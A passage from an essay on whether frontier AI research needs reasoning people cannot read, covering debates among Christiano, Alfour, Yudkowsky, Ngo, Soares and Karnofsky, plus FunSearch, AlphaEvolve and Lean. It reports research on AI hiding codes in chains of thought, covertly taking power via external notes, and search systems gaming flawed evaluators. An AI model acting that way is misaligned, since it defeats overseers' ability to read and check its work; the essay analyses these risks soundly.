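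One critic in the comments on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* drew the opposite conclusion. The critic compared two systems that are equally good at mathematics. One is a large network that answers almost immediately, and the other is a smaller network that has learned through rewards to write pages of working. The critic would choose the smaller network because it does less of its work inside the black box. The post's author replied that this comparison assumes that level of ability, when the first question is whether developers should reach it at all. The author thought it an advantage that language models without such training are weaker.

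The author and the critic agreed that reinforcement learning makes a given model both more capable and riskier. But the critic expected economic and political pressure to keep abilities rising regardless of what anyone preferred, and so compared ways of reaching the same level of ability. The author was comparing a world that has such systems with a world that holds back from building them.

Another commenter doubted that the chain of thought shows more than a small part of either network's computation. The critic agreed that nobody should assume the chain of thought is faithful, but thought the problem was manageable. For instance, developers could regularly paraphrase the text during training, which would disrupt a code hidden in the exact wording. The author feared that a model with strong enough incentives would find a way around this.

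Readable steps don't require open-ended reinforcement learning, because people can train a model on examples of each step, as Ought proposes. But if both sides of this exchange are right that models trained with such learning are more capable, a laboratory that refuses to use it may have to give up some of the hardest problems.

### A whole that no part reveals

Even if people can read and approve every step, the steps may together produce a result they would reject. Suppose a system analyses a drug trial in five stages, and at each stage a worker chooses between two standard methods, such as two ways of handling missing data, so that there are 32 possible analyses. If every worker picks the method that makes the drug look slightly better, a supervisor who checks each choice separately will find nothing wrong, but the final result could still be badly biased.

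Christiano and Alfour discussed a more extreme version of this problem on 11 December 2022, in an exchange Conjecture published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Alfour worried about AI systems that store information outside themselves, for instance in notes on the internet. Christiano agreed that, in principle, a network with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that never happen inside the network. The combination could even work deliberately to take power from people without anything inside the network representing that aim, so someone who inspected only the network would miss it.

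They were talking about a trained network and its workspace, and did not discuss systems made of readable steps. Those systems have an advantage here because a supervisor can read their plain-language notes, but they also have a weakness because factored cognition deliberately gives each worker a narrow view.

Christiano thought Alfour's broader argument was incomplete. Alfour expected an AI system to become part of a larger system that would be hard to control. Christiano called this "buck-passing", because it moved the difficulty to the larger system without explaining why that system would be hard to control. Alfour also expected the change to happen very quickly. Christiano answered that AI would speed up people's efforts to deal with the problem too, so Alfour needed a reason to think the danger would grow faster than people's ability to manage it.

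A designer can also add steps for checking the work as a whole. In the drug trial, another worker could run all 32 analyses and report whether the benefit appears in most of them. This is a good remedy for a bias statisticians already know about. It is harder to write a question that exposes a pattern nobody has thought of, and a worker who sees only summaries may have little chance of noticing it unprompted.

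### Dividing a question nobody understands yet

In the same discussion, Alfour made a remark that counts against Cognitive Emulation, the proposal his company, Conjecture, published eleven weeks later. He said that people are very bad at dividing complex concepts into smaller, more manageable ones unless they have a lot of quantitative feedback. He was thinking mainly of psychology, sociology and philosophy. He added that people are also bad at creating such feedback for abstract subjects and at agreeing about those subjects.

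Christiano replied that AI safety offers more feedback than Alfour suggested. If a safety method depends on understanding the inside of a model, researchers can test now whether they understand the inside of a harmless one. This replaces a vague question with a narrower one that an experiment can answer. Scientists often make progress this way, but they first have to find a narrow question that captures what matters in the vague one.

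The drug trial was easy to divide into steps because doctors and statisticians already know how trials go wrong. They learned this partly from outcomes, when later studies contradicted a trial's results. This is a difficulty for Ought, which wants to use readable steps where outcomes are missing. Ought could reply that people may learn to reason well on questions with known answers and then apply the same habits to questions without them. That seems reasonable for another drug trial, but much less certain for a field whose basic concepts are wrong.

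In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. One of them might have divided the study of fire into questions about how much phlogiston each material contains and how much the air can absorb. Another chemist could have read and approved every question, even though the questions all wrongly assumed that phlogiston exists.

However, people can abandon a bad way of dividing a problem. In Ought's procedure for the iron-supplement question, if no study passes the checks, the researcher loosens the question and starts again. A larger system could similarly try several readable divisions and drop those that make no progress. It would need some sign that a division was failing. Chemists had one, because metals get heavier when they burn in air, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Alfour had this kind of quantitative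 feedback in mind, and his objection is strongest in fields that lack it.

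## The case that frontier research needs reasoning nobody can specify in advance

Chemists eventually gave up phlogiston without having a procedure for doing so. Some AI researchers think the most valuable work in science is usually like this. A scientist notices that the accepted questions are wrong and finds better ones, but can't say beforehand how she will do it. If so, people can't give a machine the steps of frontier research, because they don't know them. A machine might still learn to do such research by trial and error, as AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions, but nobody would have written down its reasons.

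The case for this view draws on what skilled scientists fail to put into words, what happens when a researcher reaches the end of her plan, and 70 years of attempts to build human knowledge into machines.

### Skill that passes from person to person

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people can use but can't fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966. In an earlier book he had worked out the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. For a given lean, she steers into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought that much scientific skill, such as sensing that a problem is worth pursuing, was also tacit, and that beginners pick it up by working beside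 someone who has it.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took a stronger view in late 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, about what a machine would need in order to do science. Yudkowsky said that real science passes from mentor to student in a few rare lineages. He thought an institution could copy everything visible about it, including the doctorates, journals and papers, and still produce little science. He called such institutions "publication factories" and gave Chinese universities as his example. In his view, their staff rearranged scientific sentences with more understanding than GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, but still added almost nothing to knowledge.

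This is a serious worry for anyone designing a process-based system. Designers can only write down the part of research they can see, so even careful designers might build another system that produces many papers but few discoveries.

But Yudkowsky gave no figures for his sweeping claim about China, and empty papers could also come from institutions that promote people for the number of papers they publish. Such institutions will get a lot of poor papers even if everyone there knows how to do better. Apprentices may also learn things that their mentors could have written down but never did. Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle is less discouraging for machines than for people, because a computer can steer by calculation. But somebody has to find the rule for it first, and nobody has found one for choosing a good problem.

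Ngo described two pictures of discovery. In one, a scientist deliberately works towards a goal, forming and testing hypotheses. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences. Yudkowsky said that the first picture was true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in well-chosen places, and that those who chose by intuition had an intuition "trained by past success and failure". Similarly, people don't plan how to walk, but they learned as babies from falling over.

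Someone who believes in tacit knowledge might expect reinforcement learning to succeed where written instructions fail. If a scientist's intuition comes from thousands of successes and failures, her notes will leave most of it out. A machine that went through enough successes and failures of its own might develop an equivalent intuition, which would probably be just as hard to put into words.

### The gap between an ordinary person and Einstein

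Ngo doubted that science needs such a special ability. He and Yudkowsky agreed that training could give a machine some skills without much general intelligence, the broad ability that separates people from chimpanzees. Ngo expected such a machine to become better at research than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, while Yudkowsky expected it to remain worse than the best scientists. If both were right, the machine's limit would fall somewhere between that person and Einstein. Ngo thought this would be a strange coincidence, because both people have general intelligence and brains of nearly the same design.

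Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by placing the limit lower. He suspected that machines without general intelligence would be worse at science than even the person at the 10th percentile. He said GPT-3 had read more than that person but thought less deeply, and that its fluency about economics had even less to do with scientific talent than a calculator's arithmetic does. He conceded that the range from ordinary to exceptional was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

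Yudkowsky also had a reason to think that small differences in human ability could matter a great deal. Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, and Yudkowsky answered that it might never get much beyond where it is now. Ngo objected that it would be surprising if people were so close to the minimum ability needed for science. Yudkowsky replied that we should expect this, because a species that has only just begun to do science probably began as soon as its cleverest members could barely manage it. This is a fair answer about people, but a machine that learns differently need not have the same minimum.

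Paul Christiano, whose scheme for dividing questions among many workers appeared earlier, raised a possibility that would support Ngo's position. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that chess had once seemed to use all of a person's intelligence, yet a brain much smaller than an insect's could play it far better than people do. Science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but nobody knows by how much. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science, would easily outcompete people. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had trouble imagining this even for a mind as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

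When Ngo asked what thinking a machine would need to invent nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things atom by atom, Yudkowsky said it would have to throw away generalisations that had governed its earlier answers and even its earlier questions. It would also have to work out which questions to ask and invent new ways to represent them, in unfamiliar fields where simulating a billion training examples would be impractical. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did not come close, because it could not invent concepts.

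Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he still expected people to get more and more work out of narrow programs, for instance by training one to generate data for another. Yudkowsky answered that if there are too few real examples to train the program you want, there are also too few to train the one meant to generate its data.

Yudkowsky's list overlaps with Herbert Simon's account of how scientists search for better representations. Simon thought ordinary rules of thumb could guide that search, while Yudkowsky thought it needed something deeper, but neither could point to a program that had carried out such a search.

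### What later models have tested

Later language models have tested some of what Ngo and Yudkowsky said in 2021. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable, correct science papers, and no such papers followed its release in March 2023. He also mostly doubted that GPT-5 would produce them, but he was imagining GPT-3 with more layers and more training. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train the GPT-5 it released in August 2025 to reason at length before answering, so that model's successes and failures don't show what a bigger GPT-3 would have done.

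Ngo's forecast about mathematics has held up well. He predicted that machines would be able to do mathematics with shallow thinking, as they do Go, once researchers found some new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science but pointed out that machines had beaten people at Go and not at mathematics. Language models have since produced new mathematical results. It is harder to say whether the thinking behind these results was shallow, because neither man said how an outsider could measure depth.

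Ngo also proposed easier tests, such as asking a model whether prices rise when the government prints more money, or seeing whether it could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Current models answer such textbook questions easily. But Yudkowsky had said beforehand that a model could win such a debate without being able to do science, if it had read the arguments somewhere. He would have been impressed by good points that no professor had made. Ngo wasn't sure that most professors could meet that standard.

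Yudkowsky's guess that the limit lies below the 10th percentile is the hardest to judge. Today's models do some research tasks that few people of any intelligence could do. The guess was wrong if these models lack general intelligence, but if they have it, Yudkowsky can keep his view and say that they crossed the threshold. He anticipated this, saying that if a model one day did science, he would ask whether its shallow learning had added up to something deep.

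He said he would be surprised if a machine turned out to be a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he couldn't rule it out. Supporters of factored cognition hope for something similar, but with thoughts that people can read. At that rate, 600,000 shallow thoughts would replace each deep one, and a person would need 20,000 hours to read them at two minutes per thought.

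### Where the plan runs out

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares has a more detailed argument that research can't follow a plan. Karnofsky (2023) describes it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* and explains why he is only partly convinced. Soares reviewed the description and broadly endorsed it. The argument is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but it would apply to any research that moves a field forward.

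In one thought experiment, developers train a language model to imitate a researcher called Alice, who studies neural networks by working out what each neuron does. Neurons are the small computing units that make up the network. The model has about a thousand times as many weights as GPT-3 and, for the sake of argument, is capable of Alice's work. The developers use perhaps ten rounds of reinforcement learning to train it towards acting exactly as she would.

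The model first learns easy patterns, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue and that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. These patterns improve its predictions until Alice has decoded all the neurons and has to work out how they fit together. Nobody has done this before, so the model has no example to copy. Alice's plan might include an instruction to think of new insights, but it wouldn't specify how.

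Soares thinks one of two things must then be true of the model. It may have picked up general habits of pursuing goals, like Alice's. She asks what the work is for, builds a picture of the whole problem, gathers knowledge that may be useful later, and finds and removes obstacles. The training text describes people doing the same in many situations, so the model has had plenty of chances to learn these habits. They let it keep making the kind of progress Alice would make.

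Otherwise it will act without direction. It might decode the first neuron again, pick a neuron in some other network, or write at length about what it has done without getting closer to the next step. Each action would look like something Alice does, but she wouldn't do it at that point.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post gave an example of the habit Soares has in mind. He had spent several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must take a particular form, and became convinced that it didn't have to. He then asked why he had wanted that form, and whether a more general one would have some of the same useful properties. He pointed out that researchers need to do this only when they lack a correct plan. But he thought Soares overstated its importance. In his experience, competent researchers replace a wrong idea fairly quickly, and most of the difficulty is in finding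 a useful, correct one among an enormous number of possibilities.

Nobody could have listed the commenter's steps before he began, but he could explain them clearly afterwards and could have written them down as he went. Factored cognition doesn't need a complete plan, since workers decide how to divide each question when they reach it. Soares gives a strong reason to doubt that a fixed procedure can do frontier research, but to prove that the research must also be unreadable, he would need to show that researchers can't explain a new step even after finding it.

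### Whether such reasoning is dangerous

Soares concluded that training an AI system to do this kind of research would very probably make it dangerous, unless somebody found a remedy that few people were looking for. As Karnofsky points out, this conclusion depends on two separate premises. The first is that important research requires the general habits of pursuing goals. The second is that a model will learn those habits long before it learns to reliably avoid obviously harmful actions.

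Karnofsky had chosen the imitation of Alice because it seemed unusually safe, since a perfect copy of her would be as harmless as she is. Soares worries that the model would copy her pursuit of goals more accurately than her values. Alice would never murder a colleague to get his research money, but a person with terrible goals might also refrain, because murder is a bad plan. The model can therefore predict her behaviour without learning her values. Mistakes in how it pursues goals also tend to get corrected, because the model will detect that it is making no progress, but nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong idea of what is off limits. And a model that keeps re-examining the purpose of its work might revise that purpose.

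Karnofsky estimated that Soares was about 85 percent confident in this view. Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely, and he doubted both premises. He understood creative intellectual work differently from Soares, and could imagine an unreflective system that was stupid in many ways doing excellent alignment research. He also thought a realistic amount of training might teach a model to avoid egregious acts. He had discussed related questions with several machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, and believed they had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was far from sure.

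Soares said his confidence came from a sort of game he had played in his head. He would imagine a way for the trained system to go wrong, then a training example that would have corrected it, then a subtler way to go wrong, and so on. He admitted that the moves were all made up and that two players would struggle to agree on which were far-fetched. One commenter found the emphasis on reflection implausible and doubted that top scientists had done a huge amount of philosophy or self-examination. But Soares had a fairly modest change in mind, in which a researcher develops new concepts and starts to think in new ways.

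Karnofsky suggested that Soares should become less confident if an AI system trained with roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper. Karnofsky himself would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, while producing nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought people had often placed their hopes in alignment work that obviously wouldn't succeed.

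In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky about Ngo's objections, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about the need for such reasoning but disagreed about the danger. Shah agreed that a plan with a large effect on the world requires forecasting consequences, looking for obstacles and finding ways round them. But he expected machines' rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amounted to this kind of planning, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, people will have time to study systems of intermediate ability and see how much of their reasoning they can follow.

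Shah also argued that powerful planning is frightening only if the system aims it at a bad goal. To cause harm, a system that only writes plans for people to carry out would have to make a harmful plan so complicated that nobody saw where it led. Yudkowsky objected that a useful plan for nanotechnology might consist of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and that no person could check what they were all for. He thought an AI system that does important alignment research would be dangerous because of the power of the work, whatever method the system uses.

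These arguments about danger don't affect whether the reasoning is needed. Someone could agree with Soares about how research works and conclude that nobody should build a machine to do it. If Karnofsky's unreflective researcher is possible, people might get the discoveries without the habits that worry Soares, though the researcher's reasoning could still be unreadable.

### The bitter lesson

Ought's phrase "bitter lesson" comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped create reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

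Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game and complained that people don't play that way. Go researchers also put much effort into avoiding search by using knowledge of the game, but the programs that succeeded some 20 years later used search and learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods that needed far more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that had much less knowledge built in.

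Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs because it works for a while. During a single project the available computation hardly changes, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a longer period computation becomes much cheaper, but the programs full of human knowledge stop improving, and the knowledge can even hinder further progress. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. He wants machines that can discover as people do, without containing what people have already discovered.

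That is close to a direct argument against Cognitive Emulation, which depends on describing human thought well enough to reproduce its steps. But none of Sutton's examples is scientific research. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints the essay and asks what range of problems the lesson holds for. A computer can play millions of games of Go and immediately check who won, and people can supply recordings of speech with the correct words. A new theory of physics has no such quick check or supply of correct answers. Yudkowsky made the same point when he said that some fields take too much computation to simulate. Those who expect trial and error to produce frontier science must therefore hope that a machine can learn on problems that are easy to simulate or check and apply the ability to problems that are not. Soares's general habits might carry over in this way.

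Sutton's view also counts against relying on language models that only imitate human writing. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed an audience a video of an infant crawling and examining toys. He argued that people can generate new knowledge through this kind of experience, while language models trained on human text still can't.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere and was as necessary as ever. The networks that label images well have a front end that people designed to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the rest of the structure, label the training images and decide how to train the network. If the designers leave something out, the network may never learn it. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45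 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Brooks also thought that the cost of computation made Sutton's approach unsustainable. That prediction now looks wrong, because developers have since trained far larger models and got much better results. His point about ingenuity is stronger, because even the program that found synthecin learned its preferences within a search that people had designed.

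Even if Sutton's lesson holds for science, it concerns how much designers should build in, not how much people can understand afterwards. In a massive chess search, each comparison between moves is simple, but there are far too many for anyone to follow. A language model trained by reinforcement learning can write out a line of reasoning that no designer planned but that a mathematician can check. The record gives good grounds for letting machines find their own steps when results are easy to score, but not for predicting whether people will understand those steps.

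### An argument about a particle accelerator

Christiano described a dilemma in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons that no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse every time, they permanently give up many things the AI could do.

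Christiano's iterated amplification is meant to keep people in charge of systems more capable than they are. A person using it could ask her copies of the model to break the physics argument for a design into parts and explain them. This may work if the argument is merely very long. If it relies on new concepts, she might learn them, as students learn quantum mechanics. But if the system selected the design because a network gave it a high score, there may be no argument to explain.

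A laboratory could more easily refuse designs it couldn't follow if every other laboratory refused them too. Otherwise, a rival might build one. Christiano said that competition was in some sense the only reason AI posed a problem, since people who could take their time would go slowly and try to understand.

Physicists could also test a design before approving it, even without understanding why the AI chose it. They could simulate the beam and test a prototype magnet before paying for the whole accelerator.

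## Opaque search with checked results, and where no check exists

Physicists who test a magnet before building an AI-designed accelerator are taking a middle course. They accept an opaque search if its result passes a verifier, a procedure that tests whether a result is correct. This works best when solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

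Some mathematicians object that a verified answer can leave out the understanding they most wanted. Other critics say that nobody can verify a deep new theory when it first appears, so opaque search with checked results can't reach the most important discoveries.

### How FunSearch finds programs

In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. A player can pick 20 cards that contain no set, but not 21. Mathematicians call a collection with no set a cap set, and study versions of the game with any number of features, n. They know the size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6. When n is 8 there are 6,561 cards, far too many to try every collection.

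*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a cap set of 512 cards for n = 8. The largest previously known had 496.

FunSearch looks for a short program that chooses the cards. People wrote most of this program in advance. The program starts with no cards and keeps adding the one with the highest priority, skipping any card that would complete a set. A language model writes only the function that calculates the priorities.

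In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, shows them to the model with the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the cards in the resulting collection. FunSearch throws away versions that crash, take too long or break the rules, and keeps the rest for later rounds. When picking versions, it favours high scores, using the same kind of exponential rule as the antibiotic search, and prefers shorter programs when scores are equal.

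FunSearch keeps several populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on one idea. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the populations and restarts each with a top program from one of the surviving populations. The language model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from choosing which of the model's attempts to build on.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues took around a million samples from the model to get their results, and only 4 of their 140 runs at n = 8 found the new 512-card cap set. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it.

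Nobody can say in detail why the model wrote the lines that worked, but checking the result is easy. For any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set, so a checker can go through all 130,816 pairs in the collection and confirm that the card completing each set isn't in the collection.

The winning programs were also fairly readable. On a related problem, the team noticed that one program treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and found that the collection stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then restricted the search to collections with this kind of symmetry, which made it much smaller. The largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the search raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2184 before anyone spotted the symmetry, and to 2.2202 afterwards. About four-fifths of the gain came after people had learned something from reading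 a program. The best proven upper bound for C is 2.756, so a large gap remains.

FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules usually did this only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise chose a bin with more space, which avoided leaving small gaps that nothing would ever fill. A warehouse manager could understand from this why the method works. In a simulated test with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the common rule used 3.79 percent more.

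### AlphaEvolve and the people who guide it

FunSearch changes one short function at a time and needs millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, and needs only thousands of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known constructions on about 75 percent of them and beat them on about 20 percent.

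AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that the search setup affected how much they could understand. In what they call search mode, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for a good construction. Each program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. The final construction may come from a chain of specialised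 programs that are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the construction itself.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for problems of many sizes. This is harder, but it can reveal a pattern that people can use. One such program built sets in three dimensions out of complicated surfaces. The team simplified the idea by hand, added probability theory and got a better result than AlphaEvolve or earlier mathematicians had. Terence Tao, a member of the team, wrote a separate paper about it.

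People can greatly affect how well these searches do. On a two-dimensional version of the same problem, AlphaEvolve fell far short of the best known construction until the team told it what size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions.

Some AlphaEvolve users could usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. Someone still has to define a good outcome for an outcome-based search, and researchers may learn what that is only by watching the search go wrong.

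### How good a check has to be

Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is right and that the check never makes a mistake. The chance that 30,000 independent tries include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

A search can therefore succeed with very poor guesses, provided that it can make a lot of them.

Now suppose that the check also passes 1 percent of wrong proposals. On average, 30,000 tries will include 3 right answers, all of which pass, and nearly 30,000 wrong ones, of which about 300 pass. Only about 1 percent of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't raise that percentage, because the numbers of right and wrong answers grow in proportion. A second check with the same error rate would leave about 3 wrong answers beside the 3 right ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. If both checks pass the same wrong answers, all 300 or so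 remain.

Better proposals also make an imperfect check more useful. In the antibiotic search, 13 of the 79 molecules tested in the laboratory stopped the bacterium. If a test passed those 13 and wrongly passed 1 percent of the other 66, about 95 percent of the molecules it passed would be ones that stop the bacterium.

This arithmetic assumes that wrong proposals pass by chance. A search that builds on its own high scorers can do worse than the arithmetic predicts, because a proposal that exploits a flaw in the check gets a high score and is used to generate the next round. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen and called it cheating. For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. Ought worries about this kind of gaming,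 and it happened even in pure mathematics, where scores are unusually precise.

Many fields also lack a fast automatic check. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments, which rules out much of biology and chemistry. A team could test the final results of a search in a laboratory, as the antibiotic team did, but it couldn't test a million proposals that way.

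### What Lean guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest checks. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or machines write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A language model can make mistakes while writing a proof, because the kernel will reject any version that contains one. Readers can accept the finished proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust the kernel and confirm that nobody has added an extra assumption.

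The guarantee applies to the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they had in mind. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, which don't include negative numbers. Someone who forgot this could try to prove a theorem about the difference between two quantities and get a valid proof of a different theorem. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions carefully but can skip the proof, which is usually far longer.

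Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to check one of AlphaEvolve's constructions. The problem was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction of a three-dimensional space with a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds such sets, and another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for their size and a proof. Comparing the formula with the actual sizes in several cases gave the team some confidence, but to be certain, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into Lean.

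In four dimensions this no longer worked. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much deeper part of number theory, and AlphaProof couldn't handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof themselves. When automatic checks aren't available, the middle course depends on reasoning that people can read.

Lean is also better at judging proofs than at guiding a search for them. FunSearch works best when the evaluator can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search for proofs outside its scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. Other kinds of system have since overcome this problem to produce the machine-written proofs of 2026.

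Mathematicians often feel that something is true long before they can prove it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls this "proof by vibe" and asks how people could make it reliable when a language model does it. Lean is a good answer when someone can write the whole argument in it, because it checks the proof the same way whether the idea began as a vague hunch or a careful plan.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

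The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They used a computer to show that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map, which took more calculations than a person could check by hand.

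In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston (1994) interpreted the controversy over the proof as a desire to understand why the theorem is true. He didn't think many people doubted the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a check of the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. That settled any remaining doubt about the proof, but it didn't give mathematicians a short reason why four colours are enough.

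Thurston thought that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they aren't trying to meet a quota of theorems. He compared this to the experience of people new to computers, who often print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise they didn't want a list of answers.

He also argued that formal definitions leave out much of what mathematicians know. The derivative of a function can be thought of as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, or what you see as you magnify a graph more and more. These ways of thinking suggest different questions, but they start to look the same when translated into exact logic. A Lean proof could therefore be complete and still omit the way of thinking that would help someone prove the next theorem.

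*The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) puts this more strongly, saying that "true statements that nobody understands are useless". It adds that mathematicians rarely write about explorations that turned out to be irrelevant to the final proof, even though these may lead to new questions. A search that keeps only what scores well could lose even more of this material.

The claim about uselessness is too strong. An engineer can use a better packing rule without knowing why it works, and a correct proof lets other mathematicians rely on the theorem. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels. They warned Thurston, an exceptionally powerful mathematician, not to assume that his informal ways of learning would work for everyone else. Expert intuition can also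 miss mistakes. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures that impressed specialists. Close reading of the manuscript later exposed a gap, which he and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair.

Thurston's objection works better as a warning against stopping at a verified result before understanding it. FunSearch's results improved because people read its programs, and one of AlphaEvolve's imperfect constructions led people to a better one, which they worked out by hand. Both verified results gave mathematicians something definite to study. But the search didn't require them to study it, and a laboratory that counted only verified results would have little reason to fund the extra work.

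### Theories that nobody can score in time

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by having a program check its answers. It has worked so well in mathematics and coding that some people expect AI to be especially good at science, where experiments can check the answers. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the history of science suggests the opposite. Patel hosts an interview podcast, and his essay grew out of a conversation with the physicist Michael Nielsen.

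His longest example is the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, as a finger held in front of your face does when you close one eye and then the other. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax, and Patel says the Greeks rejected the idea for that reason. Friedrich Bessel first measured it successfully in 1838, finding a shift of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

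The history is more complicated than Patel suggests. Little evidence survives of how Greek astronomers discussed the idea, but Archimedes reports that Aristarchus made the sphere of the stars enormously large, which would explain why astronomers saw no parallax. In the 1720s, more than a century before Bessel, James Bradley found direct evidence that the Earth moves when he discovered that the Earth's motion slightly changes the direction from which starlight seems to come. By then, most astronomers had already accepted that the Earth moves for other reasons.

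Those reasons were hard to see in 1543, when Copernicus published his version of the idea. Patel says that it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred system and was no simpler. Ptolemy had each planet move at a steady rate as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle. Copernicus disliked this and avoided it by adding small circles called epicycles. Sixteenth-century tables based on either system could misplace Mars by several degrees, so accuracy gave astronomers little reason to choose between them.

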